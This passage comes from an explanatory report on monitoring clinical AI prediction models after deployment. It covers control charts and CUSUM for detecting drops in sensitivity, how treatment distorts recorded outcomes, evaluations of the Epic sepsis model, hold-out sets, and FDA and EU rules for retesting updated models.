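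Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) made the same point by experiment in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes of brightness, and ran two public models on them. One monitor tracked each model's internal representation, the numbers it computes from an image before producing an answer, and raised an alarm in 97% of the tests. Another tracked only the outputs and raised an alarm in 52%. In six further tests, they shifted the internal numbers in directions that the model's final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. The internal monitor still raised an alarm in all six.

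The internal monitor also failed in the opposite direction. In a follow-up with two other models, the researchers shifted the models' outputs. The larger shifts made the stated probabilities less accurate, yet the monitor raised no alarm in any of the six tests. These shifts were artificial, and neither of the first two models had met the researchers' minimum for accuracy. But the same reasoning applies to the hospital alert. A new treatment can change what a pattern of vital signs leads to while the vital signs look the same as they did last year.

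A change in inputs is therefore a good reason to measure accuracy sooner, for instance by paying doctors to review a batch of recent cases. The five radiology societies recommend recording the inputs when the system is accepted and evaluating it again if they change in relevant ways.

The tests also need a lot of data. Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients and found that a test on 500 images never convincingly detected the change. With 4,000 images, the test detected it once the increase reached 40%. A small radiology department could need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

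### A control chart for the hospital alert

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that mark how far chance alone is likely to move it. For the hospital alert the measure is sensitivity and the baseline is 80%. With 500 deteriorating patients a month, the standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in the monthly figure, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points.

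The limit is conventionally set three standard errors below the baseline, which puts it at 80 − 5.4 = 74.6% here. A system whose sensitivity has not changed will fall below that only once in several hundred months. If true sensitivity drops to 70%, the next monthly result has about a 99% chance of falling below the limit.

Waiting a month could mean missing 50 extra patients, so the hospital might prefer to check weekly. Each check would then cover only about 115 deteriorating patients, which doubles the standard error to 3.7 points and lowers the limit to 68.8%. Because that is below the 70% the hospital wants to detect, the chance of an alarm is only about 39% a week. The weekly chart is still likely to give the earlier warning, with a 63% chance of an alarm within two weeks. But there is a 14% chance that it raises no alarm in four weeks, by which time the monthly chart would almost certainly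 have shown the fall.

Neither chart is much use against smaller losses:

| True sensitivity after the fall | Chance of an alarm, monthly check | Chance of an alarm, weekly check |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 10% | 2% |
| 75% | 42% | 6% |
| 70% | 99% | 39% |

At 77%, the system misses 15 more patients a month than before, and the monthly chart takes ten months on average to raise an alarm. By then the system has missed about 150 patients it would previously have flagged. The chart is slow because it treats each month separately, so four slightly low results in a row carry no more weight than one.

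### Adding up small losses

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead of comparing one window of data with another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends it for small, gradual changes, which window comparisons tend to miss. The method is older than clinical AI. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) designed a CUSUM chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds that a newborn would score poorly on a standard health check five minutes after birth.

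The hospital first decides which decline it most wants to catch, say from 80% to 70%. It starts a score S at zero and updates it after every patient who deteriorates:

S = max(0, S + w)

where w = ln(0.3/0.2) = +0.405 if the alert missed the patient, and w = ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.134 if it caught the patient.

The weights measure how strongly each result points to the lower sensitivity. A miss is one and a half times as likely at 70% sensitivity as at 80%, so it raises the score, S. A catch is slightly less likely, so it lowers S a little. If the alert misses two patients, catches one and misses another, S goes from zero to 0.41, 0.81, 0.68 and then 1.08. It takes about three catches to cancel one miss, so S tends to climb once the system misses more than one patient in four. S cannot go below zero, because otherwise a good year could build up a negative score that would hide a later bad month.

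The hospital raises an alarm when S reaches a limit. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but means a real decline takes longer to detect. The figures below are approximate.

| Alarm limit for S | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | 7 days |
| 5 | 14 months | 9 days |
| 6 | 3 years | 11 days |

Each step up the table delays detection by two days and removes most of the false alarms, so a limit of 5 or 6 looks sensible for this hospital. With a limit of 5, the method detects a fall to 75% after about a month on average. The weekly chart would need about 16 weeks, although it also raises fewer false alarms. The method's speed advantage depends on staff recording every outcome promptly. If the ward clerk enters them in a batch at the end of the month, neither method can detect a fall before then.

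The weights can also account for patients' own risk. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, did this for two commercial chest X-ray products at an NHS trust. They had no outcome data, so they compared how often each product reported each finding with the rate expected from patients' age and sex. An influx of older patients, who have more abnormal X-rays, should not then set off an alarm.

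### Watching many measures at once

A hospital rarely uses only one chart. It may chart sensitivity, alert rate, missing data and calibration for each ward, and every chart adds false alarms. If 20 independent charts each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 64%.

Luis and colleagues set their limits so that each chart would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, and ran a chart for every finding, product and direction of change. They got four signals, one of them for an enlarged or displaced-looking main artery that one product reported less often than expected. They did not correct for the number of charts, so some signals may be due to chance, as they acknowledge. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells the monitoring platform, which is another reason for a hospital to want the result repeated elsewhere.

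The standard correction is to divide the allowance among the 20 charts, so that each has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, but this makes every chart slower to detect a real decline. Most hospitals would do better to pick two or three measures whose limits trigger action and use the others afterwards to find the cause. A decline confined to a small group of patients may then never show up on the main charts, so the bias audit needs to check for it.

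### What monitoring has found in practice

The mammography AI provides the best recent example of a problem found in live use. After testing it on past images, Kelly and colleagues ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 London screening sites, without affecting anyone's care. They had set the alert threshold for this 2023 trial using images from 2016. After about two weeks, they checked the recall rate, the share of women the system would have called back for further tests. It was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, the latter still about twice the human rate.

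The AUC stayed at 0.98 throughout, the same as on the old images, because the system still ranked women equally well. The problem was where the threshold was set. A hospital that tracked only AUC, the measure much of the research literature reports, would have missed it. Tracking sensitivity would not have helped either, because the whole trial included only 73 women with cancers found at screening. With so few cases, limits set three standard errors from a baseline of 80% would have been 14 points away on each side.

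Simple counts were also enough to reveal failures at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* on 17 imaging algorithms, built by the clinic, that together run more than 10,000 times a week. A weekly email of run counts and a set of control charts showed that two had dropped to zero. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to a type of brain scan, so the software stopped sending those scans to the algorithm until the team corrected the routing. In the other, a change in the computer architecture had cut the algorithm off, and the team retired it because another model already did the job. Both algorithms had stopped running rather than become less accurate, and no complaint had reached the team before the monitoring showed the problem.

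There is weaker evidence that monitoring can detect a loss of accuracy without using outcomes, because it comes mostly from replaying old records. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts death within two weeks and simulated its use on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector compared the model's outputs over time and used no outcomes. It raised an alarm when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the model had become worse for some patients, with AUC falling by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease. The detector found no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive test for heart muscle damage, a change that would have worried a cautious manager. It also found no overall shift for the pandemic period, and picked up only April 2020 when the researchers looked at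 two-week windows.

Other studies have found no decline, but they may not have been able to detect one. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) followed a model in Amsterdam that predicts whether a blood culture will show an infection. Over a year and 3,035 emergency visits, the share of patients admitted to hospital fell outside its control limits, while all the accuracy measures stayed within theirs. The researchers concluded that the model was robust. But only about 13% of the cultures were positive, or about 34 a month, and the monthly AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without crossing a limit, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. The study usefully shows that there was no drastic decline, but this is weaker than the researchers' conclusion.

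Monitoring can also fail because a system doesn't keep its data long enough. Luis and colleagues meant to analyse a second NHS trust, but the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days and they extracted the data too late. Whoever sets up a monitoring system should decide at the start how long to keep its records.

### From an alarm to an action

An alarm shows that something has probably changed. The first step is to rule out simple explanations, such as a broken data feed, a new form that changes how staff record outcomes, or a coding error in the monitoring itself. Feng and colleagues suggest a cause-and-effect diagram that lists possible causes by type, so that investigators don't stop at the first plausible one. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, tells organisations to understand the cause before changing the model. For example, retraining on data from a faulty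 analyser would build the fault into the next version.

Many organisations have not planned what to do after someone detects an anomaly. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that the next step was unclear. Stanford Health Care has tried to solve this by starting from the decisions that monitoring should inform. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework in use there, which covers whether a system runs properly, how well it performs and what effect it has. The framework ties monitoring to specific actions when a system fails. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) proposes a simple sequence of pausing, recalibrating and retiring a system, with a named person responsible for it.

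For the fictional hospital alert, the plan could look like this:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| No scores for one hour | Nurses score patients by hand, and technical staff trace the fault |
| Missing heart rates for more than 5% of patients, or fewer than 1,250 or more than 1,450 alerts in a month | Staff check the data within a day and review recent outcomes early |
| S reaches 5 | Doctors review recent misses, and ward managers remind nurses that silence from the system is no reassurance |
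| Monthly sensitivity below 74.6% | Restriction: affected wards score every patient by hand as well |
| Sensitivity clearly below what nurses achieve by hand, or a dangerous fault with no known cause | Suspension across the group |

The first four limits come from statistics or convenience, and the hospital can adjust them with experience, but the limit for suspension depends on how well staff would do without the system. At 70% sensitivity, the alert still flags 350 of the 500 patients who deteriorate each month. Switching it off would do harm if nurses working by hand would find only 300 of the 500, but would help if they would find 400. To know which is the case, the hospital must have measured how many such patients its manual scoring found before it introduced the alert. It should also keep staff in practice so that the figure remains accurate.

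During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals had to switch off a widely used sepsis alert because it could not handle the change in patients, according to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*. Hospitals in that position have to decide under pressure, which is a bad time to argue about what performance is acceptable. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* therefore calls for "stop rules" and clear ownership, and the hospital must also decide who has the authority to suspend a system.

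Written limits will also have legal weight. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a hospital to suspend its use of an AI system when it has reason to suspect a risk. A hospital that has seen the system fall below its own written limit will find it hard to argue that it had no such reason.

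## When do recorded outcomes give a false picture of performance?

A control chart can mislead when the system it monitors influences decisions, because those decisions change the outcomes it plots. If traffic planners reroute flights because a tool forecasts a conflict, the conflict never happens and the log shows a wrong forecast. Similarly, a useful hospital alert can look like a failing one when staff act on it and prevent the harm it predicted.

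### How treatment hides correct alerts

During its silent run, the fictional hospital alert flagged 400 of the 500 patients who deteriorated each month. Suppose nurses now see the alerts, and prompt treatment stops 200 of those 400 from deteriorating. The monthly records then change as follows:

| | Silent run | Alerts in use |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged before they deteriorate | 400 | 200 |
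| Missed | 100 | 100 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The model is as good as before. But the hospital's control chart has a limit of 74.6%, so it would raise an alarm in the first month, and the CUSUM chart would raise one after about ten days. Under its plan, the hospital would then restrict a system that is preventing 200 deteriorations a month.

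The figures can also improve when care gets worse. If nurses tire of false alarms and act on fewer alerts, treatment might save only 100 patients. The records would then show 400 deteriorations, 300 of them flagged, and apparent sensitivity would rise to 75%. A new baseline measured after launch is a valid comparison only while staff respond to alerts in the same way and the treatment works equally well.

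Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, reproduced the effect with a published model that uses hospital records. They altered the recorded outcomes to simulate clinicians acting on the model's warnings, and the model's AUC fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective. When they raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points in another simulation, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the positive predictive value by about 65%.

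A model retrained on such records would underestimate risk, because the 200 saved patients look like people who were never at risk. Only 15% of flagged patients now deteriorate, so the new model would estimate about half the true risk for patients like them. It would stop flagging some of them, and nurses would not treat them in time to prevent deterioration. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of QRISK3, which estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Doctors prescribe statins to people with high scores. If the drugs work, a model retrained on those people's records will underestimate the risk of similar patients.

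One model can also spoil the data for another. Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated hospitals that retrain a model, introduce a second one after the first, or run two at once. Vaid called the result "a model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*

### When harm looks like accuracy

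Acting on a model's predictions changes the outcomes used to score it, which can lower a helpful model's score and keep a harmful model's score high. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, so patients who have them no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it. These patients die sooner than they would have with treatment, which fits the model's predictions and raises its AUC.

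Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple case, in which doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was introduced, and the model divides patients into two groups. Their analysis implies that if a warning system prompts treatment for high-risk patients who previously received none, a falling AUC indicates benefit and a rising AUC indicates harm. They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has not changed outcomes. In the fictional hospital, if 30% of flagged patients still deteriorated once nurses could see the alerts, the alerts would not have prevented any deterioration.

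Accuracy after launch is therefore poor evidence of whether a system helps patients. To find out, a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without the system.

### Outcomes that nobody checked, or that arrive too late

Staff often learn the true outcome only for cases that someone chose to examine. Suppose the hospital needed a blood test to confirm deterioration, and among patients who got worse, doctors ordered it for 90% of those the system had flagged but only 30% of those it had missed. The records would then contain 360 of the 400 flagged cases and 30 of the 100 missed ones, and sensitivity would appear to be 92% instead of 80%.

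Recorded outcomes can mislead in research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. A common research definition, Sepsis-3, requires organ damage and a suspected infection, and researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for a culture and antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that this method leaves out anyone with sepsis who was never treated for it. It can also make an alert look more accurate than it is. If the alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert as correct.

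Labels based on staff actions also get the timing wrong. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians, who read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that gives two hours' warning of the official onset could therefore alert staff five hours after they would have started treatment.

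Some outcomes take so long to observe that the results are out of date when they arrive. Nobody can fully check a ten-year prediction from QRISK3 until ten years have passed, and by then treatments and patients have changed. An early check can use only the people who have already fallen ill, who may differ from those who fall ill later.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's risk several times an hour, and its inputs included antibiotics. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. This in effect trained the model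 to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the university published a test of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays. They used a definition of sepsis closer to that of the US health authorities and counted only scores from before sepsis began. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Clinicians had already given most sepsis patients antibiotics on time. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 (7%) whose antibiotics were late or missing.

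Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it begins. But hospitals buying the product needed to know whether it would give their staff new information, and they could not learn that using Epic's definition.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this directly on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They looked for the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients). In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then scored the model three times,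 leaving out more of the late predictions each time:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so alerts issued at random would also have been right about 5% of the time. Most of the model's apparent skill came from predictions made after staff had begun to act.

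The 0.47 probably makes the model look a little worse than it was. Any model has less data early in a stay, and a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also dropped, from 0.60 to 0.51. Kamran and colleagues also used each patient's highest score. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within about five hours, while most other patients stayed for days and so had more chances of a high score. Even so, this version probably gave Michigan's clinicians little early warning.

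In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, clinicians could see the Epic sepsis model's alerts for 285 emergency patients, while the system silenced alerts for 313 others, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. MetroHealth reported that patients with visible alerts received antibiotics significantly faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The hospital ended the trial early and turned the alerts on for everyone, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

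The two results are compatible. MetroHealth sent its alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors, and an alert that only confirms a doctor's suspicion can still get the drug to the patient sooner. The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common. But the MetroHealth trial was small, took place at one hospital and stopped early, which tends to exaggerate benefits.

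### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system trains on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues evaluated the new version on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis, the new version's AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

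These hospitals were already using the alerts, so the alerts may have influenced the orders that define sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived. This is reassuring but does not rule out the problem, because the hospitals had already been using the old version's alerts.

A silent run, in which clinicians don't see the scores, avoids this weakness. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version this way on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under Sepsis-3, it stayed the same when they left out predictions made after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but that result means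 little because they had used the culture or the antibiotics to date the Sepsis-3 cases. When they left out predictions made after the first lactate test, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, a real drop but still far better than the old version's performance at Michigan.

Measured performance also depends on how results are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that many researchers judge a sepsis model by one overall result for each patient. Wong and colleagues did this, but they also judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 per patient and 0.75 per prediction, and the positive predictive value fell from 13% to 2%. The per-patient method suits a hospital that puts patients on a watch list once, while the per-prediction method is closer to the experience of a nurse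 who has to decide whether to act immediately each time a score appears.

The second version is clearly better at predicting sepsis, but neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues set out to determine whether it saves lives.

### Testing before anyone sees the output

Running a model silently is the cleanest way to measure its accuracy, because scores that nobody sees cannot change anyone's care. It can also keep a faulty model from being launched. *The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes a model that predicts a blocked kidney in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, in a silent run on new patients. The researchers traced the failure to differences in the children's ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After corrections, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review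 of the field, reports that such trials still have no agreed standard.

A silent run delays any benefit from the system. If the hospital alert would prevent 200 deteriorations a month, a three-month silent run leaves 600 unprevented. The wait is usually justified, because the hospital can't know the benefit beforehand and the alert might equally send nurses to the wrong bedsides. Once staff depend on a system, however, it is difficult to silence it again. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care. Running only the new version silently does not solve the problem, because the old version's alerts still change the outcomes.

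Kamran's method of scoring only the predictions made before treatment is much easier to apply, since it uses records a hospital already has. The result depends on which sign of suspicion the hospital uses as the cutoff. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.61 for predictions made before an order for fluids but 0.53 for those made before a blood culture. The method prevents what staff already knew from inflating a model's score, but it doesn't correct for the patients whom the alert saved, who still appear in the records as false alarms.

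### Withholding alerts at random

After launch, a hospital can still collect data that the system hasn't influenced by hiding its scores from doctors for some randomly chosen patients, whom Chislett and colleagues call a hold-out set. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the system, so their outcomes show how well it predicts and can safely be used to retrain it. Comparing their outcomes with those of the other patients also shows whether the alerts help.

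In the fictional hospital, a hold-out set of 10% contains 1,000 patients a month, of whom 50 deteriorate. The system silently flags 40 of them, and 20 of those would have stayed well if a nurse had seen the alert. The hospital would need ten months to measure sensitivity as precisely as it did in one month of silent running, and 200 patients would avoidably deteriorate in that time. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives methods for choosing the hold-out size that best balances the accuracy of the updated model against the number of patients who go without it.

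The ethical objection is that a doctor owes each patient the best available care, and these patients lose something useful for the benefit of others, usually without having agreed to it. Asking for consent would help, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a model retrained on them could work badly for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues think scores from the Epic sepsis model clearly should not be withheld. The patients it scores are already in hospital and in immediate danger, so a missing score could lead to a death, and many are too ill to give meaningful consent.

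Defenders of hold-out sets reply that the alternative also harms patients. Without clean data, the model becomes less accurate over time or is retrained on misleading data, and every later patient gets a less accurate score. Patients in the hold-out set still have access to every treatment, and their doctors still use their own judgement. Chislett and colleagues find this argument persuasive when the danger is not immediate. Their example is a Scottish model that estimates a patient's risk of emergency admission within a year. Family doctors treat its estimate as one factor among many.

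Both sides tend to assume that the score helps. Chislett and colleagues argue that doctors can be uncertain about whether it does only when a system is new. If a trial then shows a benefit, withholding the score does harm, and if it shows none, there is no reason to keep the system. But the Epic model spread to hundreds of hospitals before anyone had established whether it helped, and Kamran's results suggest that hiding its early alerts at Michigan would have done patients very little harm. Randomly withholding the score at launch with a rule for stopping early, much as MetroHealth did, is therefore easier to defend than adopting an untested alert for everyone.

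Permanently withholding alerts for some patients is harder to justify when the alert is urgent. If sensitivity fell to 70% and nobody noticed, the fictional hospital would miss 50 more patients a month, and treatment would have saved about 25 of them. But the hold-out set prevents the hospital from saving 20 patients a month even when nothing is wrong, so it makes sense only if large declines are common and the hospital has no other way to detect them.

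Staggered introduction avoids part of the objection. The hospital starts the alert on a few wards at a time, in random order, and compares wards that have it with wards still waiting. Few hospitals could train all their staff at once, so the design may not delay anyone's care. The waiting wards can run the system silently, which provides data on accuracy that staff responses to the alert haven't affected. Chislett and colleagues cite a study that used this design to test a risk model in Welsh general practice, and Critical Care Reviews lists a 2025 trial of electronic sepsis screening on hospital wards that also used it. The analysis has to allow for changes over time, such as a flu season that starts halfway through. The data from silent running also stop once the last ward has started using the alert.

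### Correcting the figures afterwards

Causal adjustment estimates how many bad outcomes the system prevented while leaving everyone's alerts on. Ansari and colleagues estimate this by comparing treatment before and after launch. Suppose the fictional hospital used to give early treatment to 300 patients a month and now gives it to 1,300, and the treatment prevents deterioration in one in five of those who receive it. Early treatment used to prevent 60 deteriorations a month and now prevents 260, so the alert accounts for the additional 200. Adding these to the 300 recorded deteriorations gives 500. The alert missed 100 of them, so sensitivity is back at 80%.

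The correction depends on that "one in five", which the hospital has to estimate by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones. Doctors treat the sickest patients first, often for reasons that they never write down, so the comparison can easily mislead. An error affects some measures more than others:

| Estimated deteriorations prevented | Corrected sensitivity | Corrected positive predictive value |
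|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 22% |
| 200 (the true figure) | 80% | 30% |
| 300 | 83% | 37% |

In simulations, Ansari and colleagues' estimates closely tracked the true sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. Their method still needs testing on a live system. It covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, so it would need to be extended for an alert that updates its score through the day. It also requires good records of who received treatment. Vaid goes further and recommends that health systems track every patient whose care a prediction has affected.

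The fictional hospital can use one of Ansari and colleagues' results without adjustment. If the system influences care only through its alerts, it does not change the outcomes of unflagged patients. The hospital can therefore chart its misses, which normally number about 100 a month, with an upper limit of 130. A fall in sensitivity to 70% would raise misses to about 150, and the chart would have a 95% chance of detecting the fall within a month. Misses also rise when more seriously ill patients arrive, so an alarm still needs investigating. They also rise if nurses check patients less often because the system has not flagged them, which the hospital would want to know.

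## What must be retested when the system is changed?

Validation results hold for one version of a system, in one place and for one use. When any of these changes, part of the evidence goes out of date, and someone has to work out which part. This is hardest when nobody announces the change. A hospital knows when it changes its own alert threshold, but the supplier of a general-purpose language model can update it without telling the developer who built a medical product on it.

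| Change | Who makes it | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New alert threshold | Deploying organisation | Sensitivity and number of alerts, recalculated from stored scores |
| New ward or hospital | Deploying organisation | All local measurements, in a silent run at the new site |
| New use | Deploying organisation | Everything, as for a new system |
| Retrained model or new version | Developer | Both versions on the same cases, then a check at each site |
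| Update to a general-purpose model inside the product | Third party | The finished product, on the developer's full set of tests |

A new threshold takes little work to test because the model's scores stay the same. Staff can use last quarter's records to count how many patients it would have flagged, but they can't tell from that count how nurses would respond to twice as many alerts.

A new use is a change that is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. Suppose the fictional hospital group starts sending patients home a day early if the system has raised no alert. Each month, 100 of the 8,650 unflagged patients deteriorate, or about one in 86. A nurse may notice such a patient on the ward, but there may be nobody to do so at home. The model's sensitivity is still 80%, but the hospital group has no evidence that this is good enough for deciding who goes home.

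### The FDA's change control plans

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Developers generally need a new submission for later changes, which is awkward for a model they want to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the device. The developer can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025 to replace the final version of December 2024.

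Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists specific, limited changes that someone can verify. It states how often they may happen, whether they are automatic, and whether all customers get the same update.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining method, tests and pass marks for each change. It also covers how the developer will release the update, monitor it and withdraw it if necessary. The tests must show that the update has not made anything else worse.
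- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including unintended bias, both singly and in combination.

Changes must be tested together because two changes that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. A developer might retrain a heart monitor to ignore brief spikes and also adapt it to a new sensor that takes fewer readings. The monitor could then dismiss a real emergency because it appeared in only one reading.

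In the guidance's example of patient-monitoring software, an authorised plan lets the developer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, because the software still does the job that the FDA examined. The developer needs a new submission to claim that the software predicts something new.

Although the guidance is non-binding, an authorised plan becomes part of the device's description, and a developer that departs from it may be breaking the law. Most changes to a plan need a new submission, so a developer whose new version fails a test cannot simply lower the pass mark. But the pass marks apply to the developer's test data, so a new version can meet all of them and still do worse in a particular hospital. The hospital therefore needs to know when an update is coming and run its own check.

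### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after sale that the developer did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

The main difference is who approves the plan. In the United States, it is the FDA. In the EU, a developer allowed to assess its own product will also approve its own plan and judge whether a later change falls within it. Such judgements can be difficult. If an unplanned retraining lowers sensitivity from a declared 80% to 79%, lawyers could argue either way about whether it affects compliance with the Act's accuracy requirement.

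Under Article 25, a deploying organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties. A hospital that plans to retrain a purchased alert on its own records should therefore establish whether this counts as a substantial modification before it starts.

### Testing both versions on the same patients

Suppose the developer of the fictional hospital alert offers a retrained version. The hospital runs both versions on the records of the same 500 patients who deteriorated:

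| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| Old version misses | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Total | 405 | 95 | 500 |

Sensitivity has risen from 80% to 81%. The two versions agree on 435 patients, so the comparison depends on the other 65. The new version was right about 35 of them and the old version about 30. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 62% of the time. The hospital therefore has no real evidence of an improvement.

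The hospital may still have evidence that the new version is not much worse. That can be enough if the new version raises fewer false alarms or the developer will soon stop supporting the old one. Before seeing the results, the hospital must choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of sensitivity it would accept in return for such benefits. Suppose it chooses 3 percentage points, or 15 more missed patients a month. It accepts the new version if the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity lies entirely above −3 points.

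Change in sensitivity = (35 − 30) / 500 = +1.0 point

Standard error = √(35 + 30 − (35 − 30)² / 500) / 500 = 1.6 points

The interval runs from −2.2 to +4.2 points, so the new version passes. With a margin of 2 points it would have failed.

If the hospital had instead tested each version on a different group of 500 patients and found the same 80% and 81%, the interval would run from −3.9 to +5.9 points. Chance differences between the two groups add to the uncertainty, so the new version would fail with either margin. To match the precision of the paired test, the hospital would need about 1,200 deteriorating patients in each group.

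The hospital also has to compare the versions on patients who did not deteriorate, because a new version could catch five more patients just by raising hundreds more alerts. It should compare each new version with both the latest one and the one it first approved. Otherwise, four updates could each lose 3 points and still pass, leaving the system 12 points worse than the version the hospital approved.

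### Why 30 new misses need study

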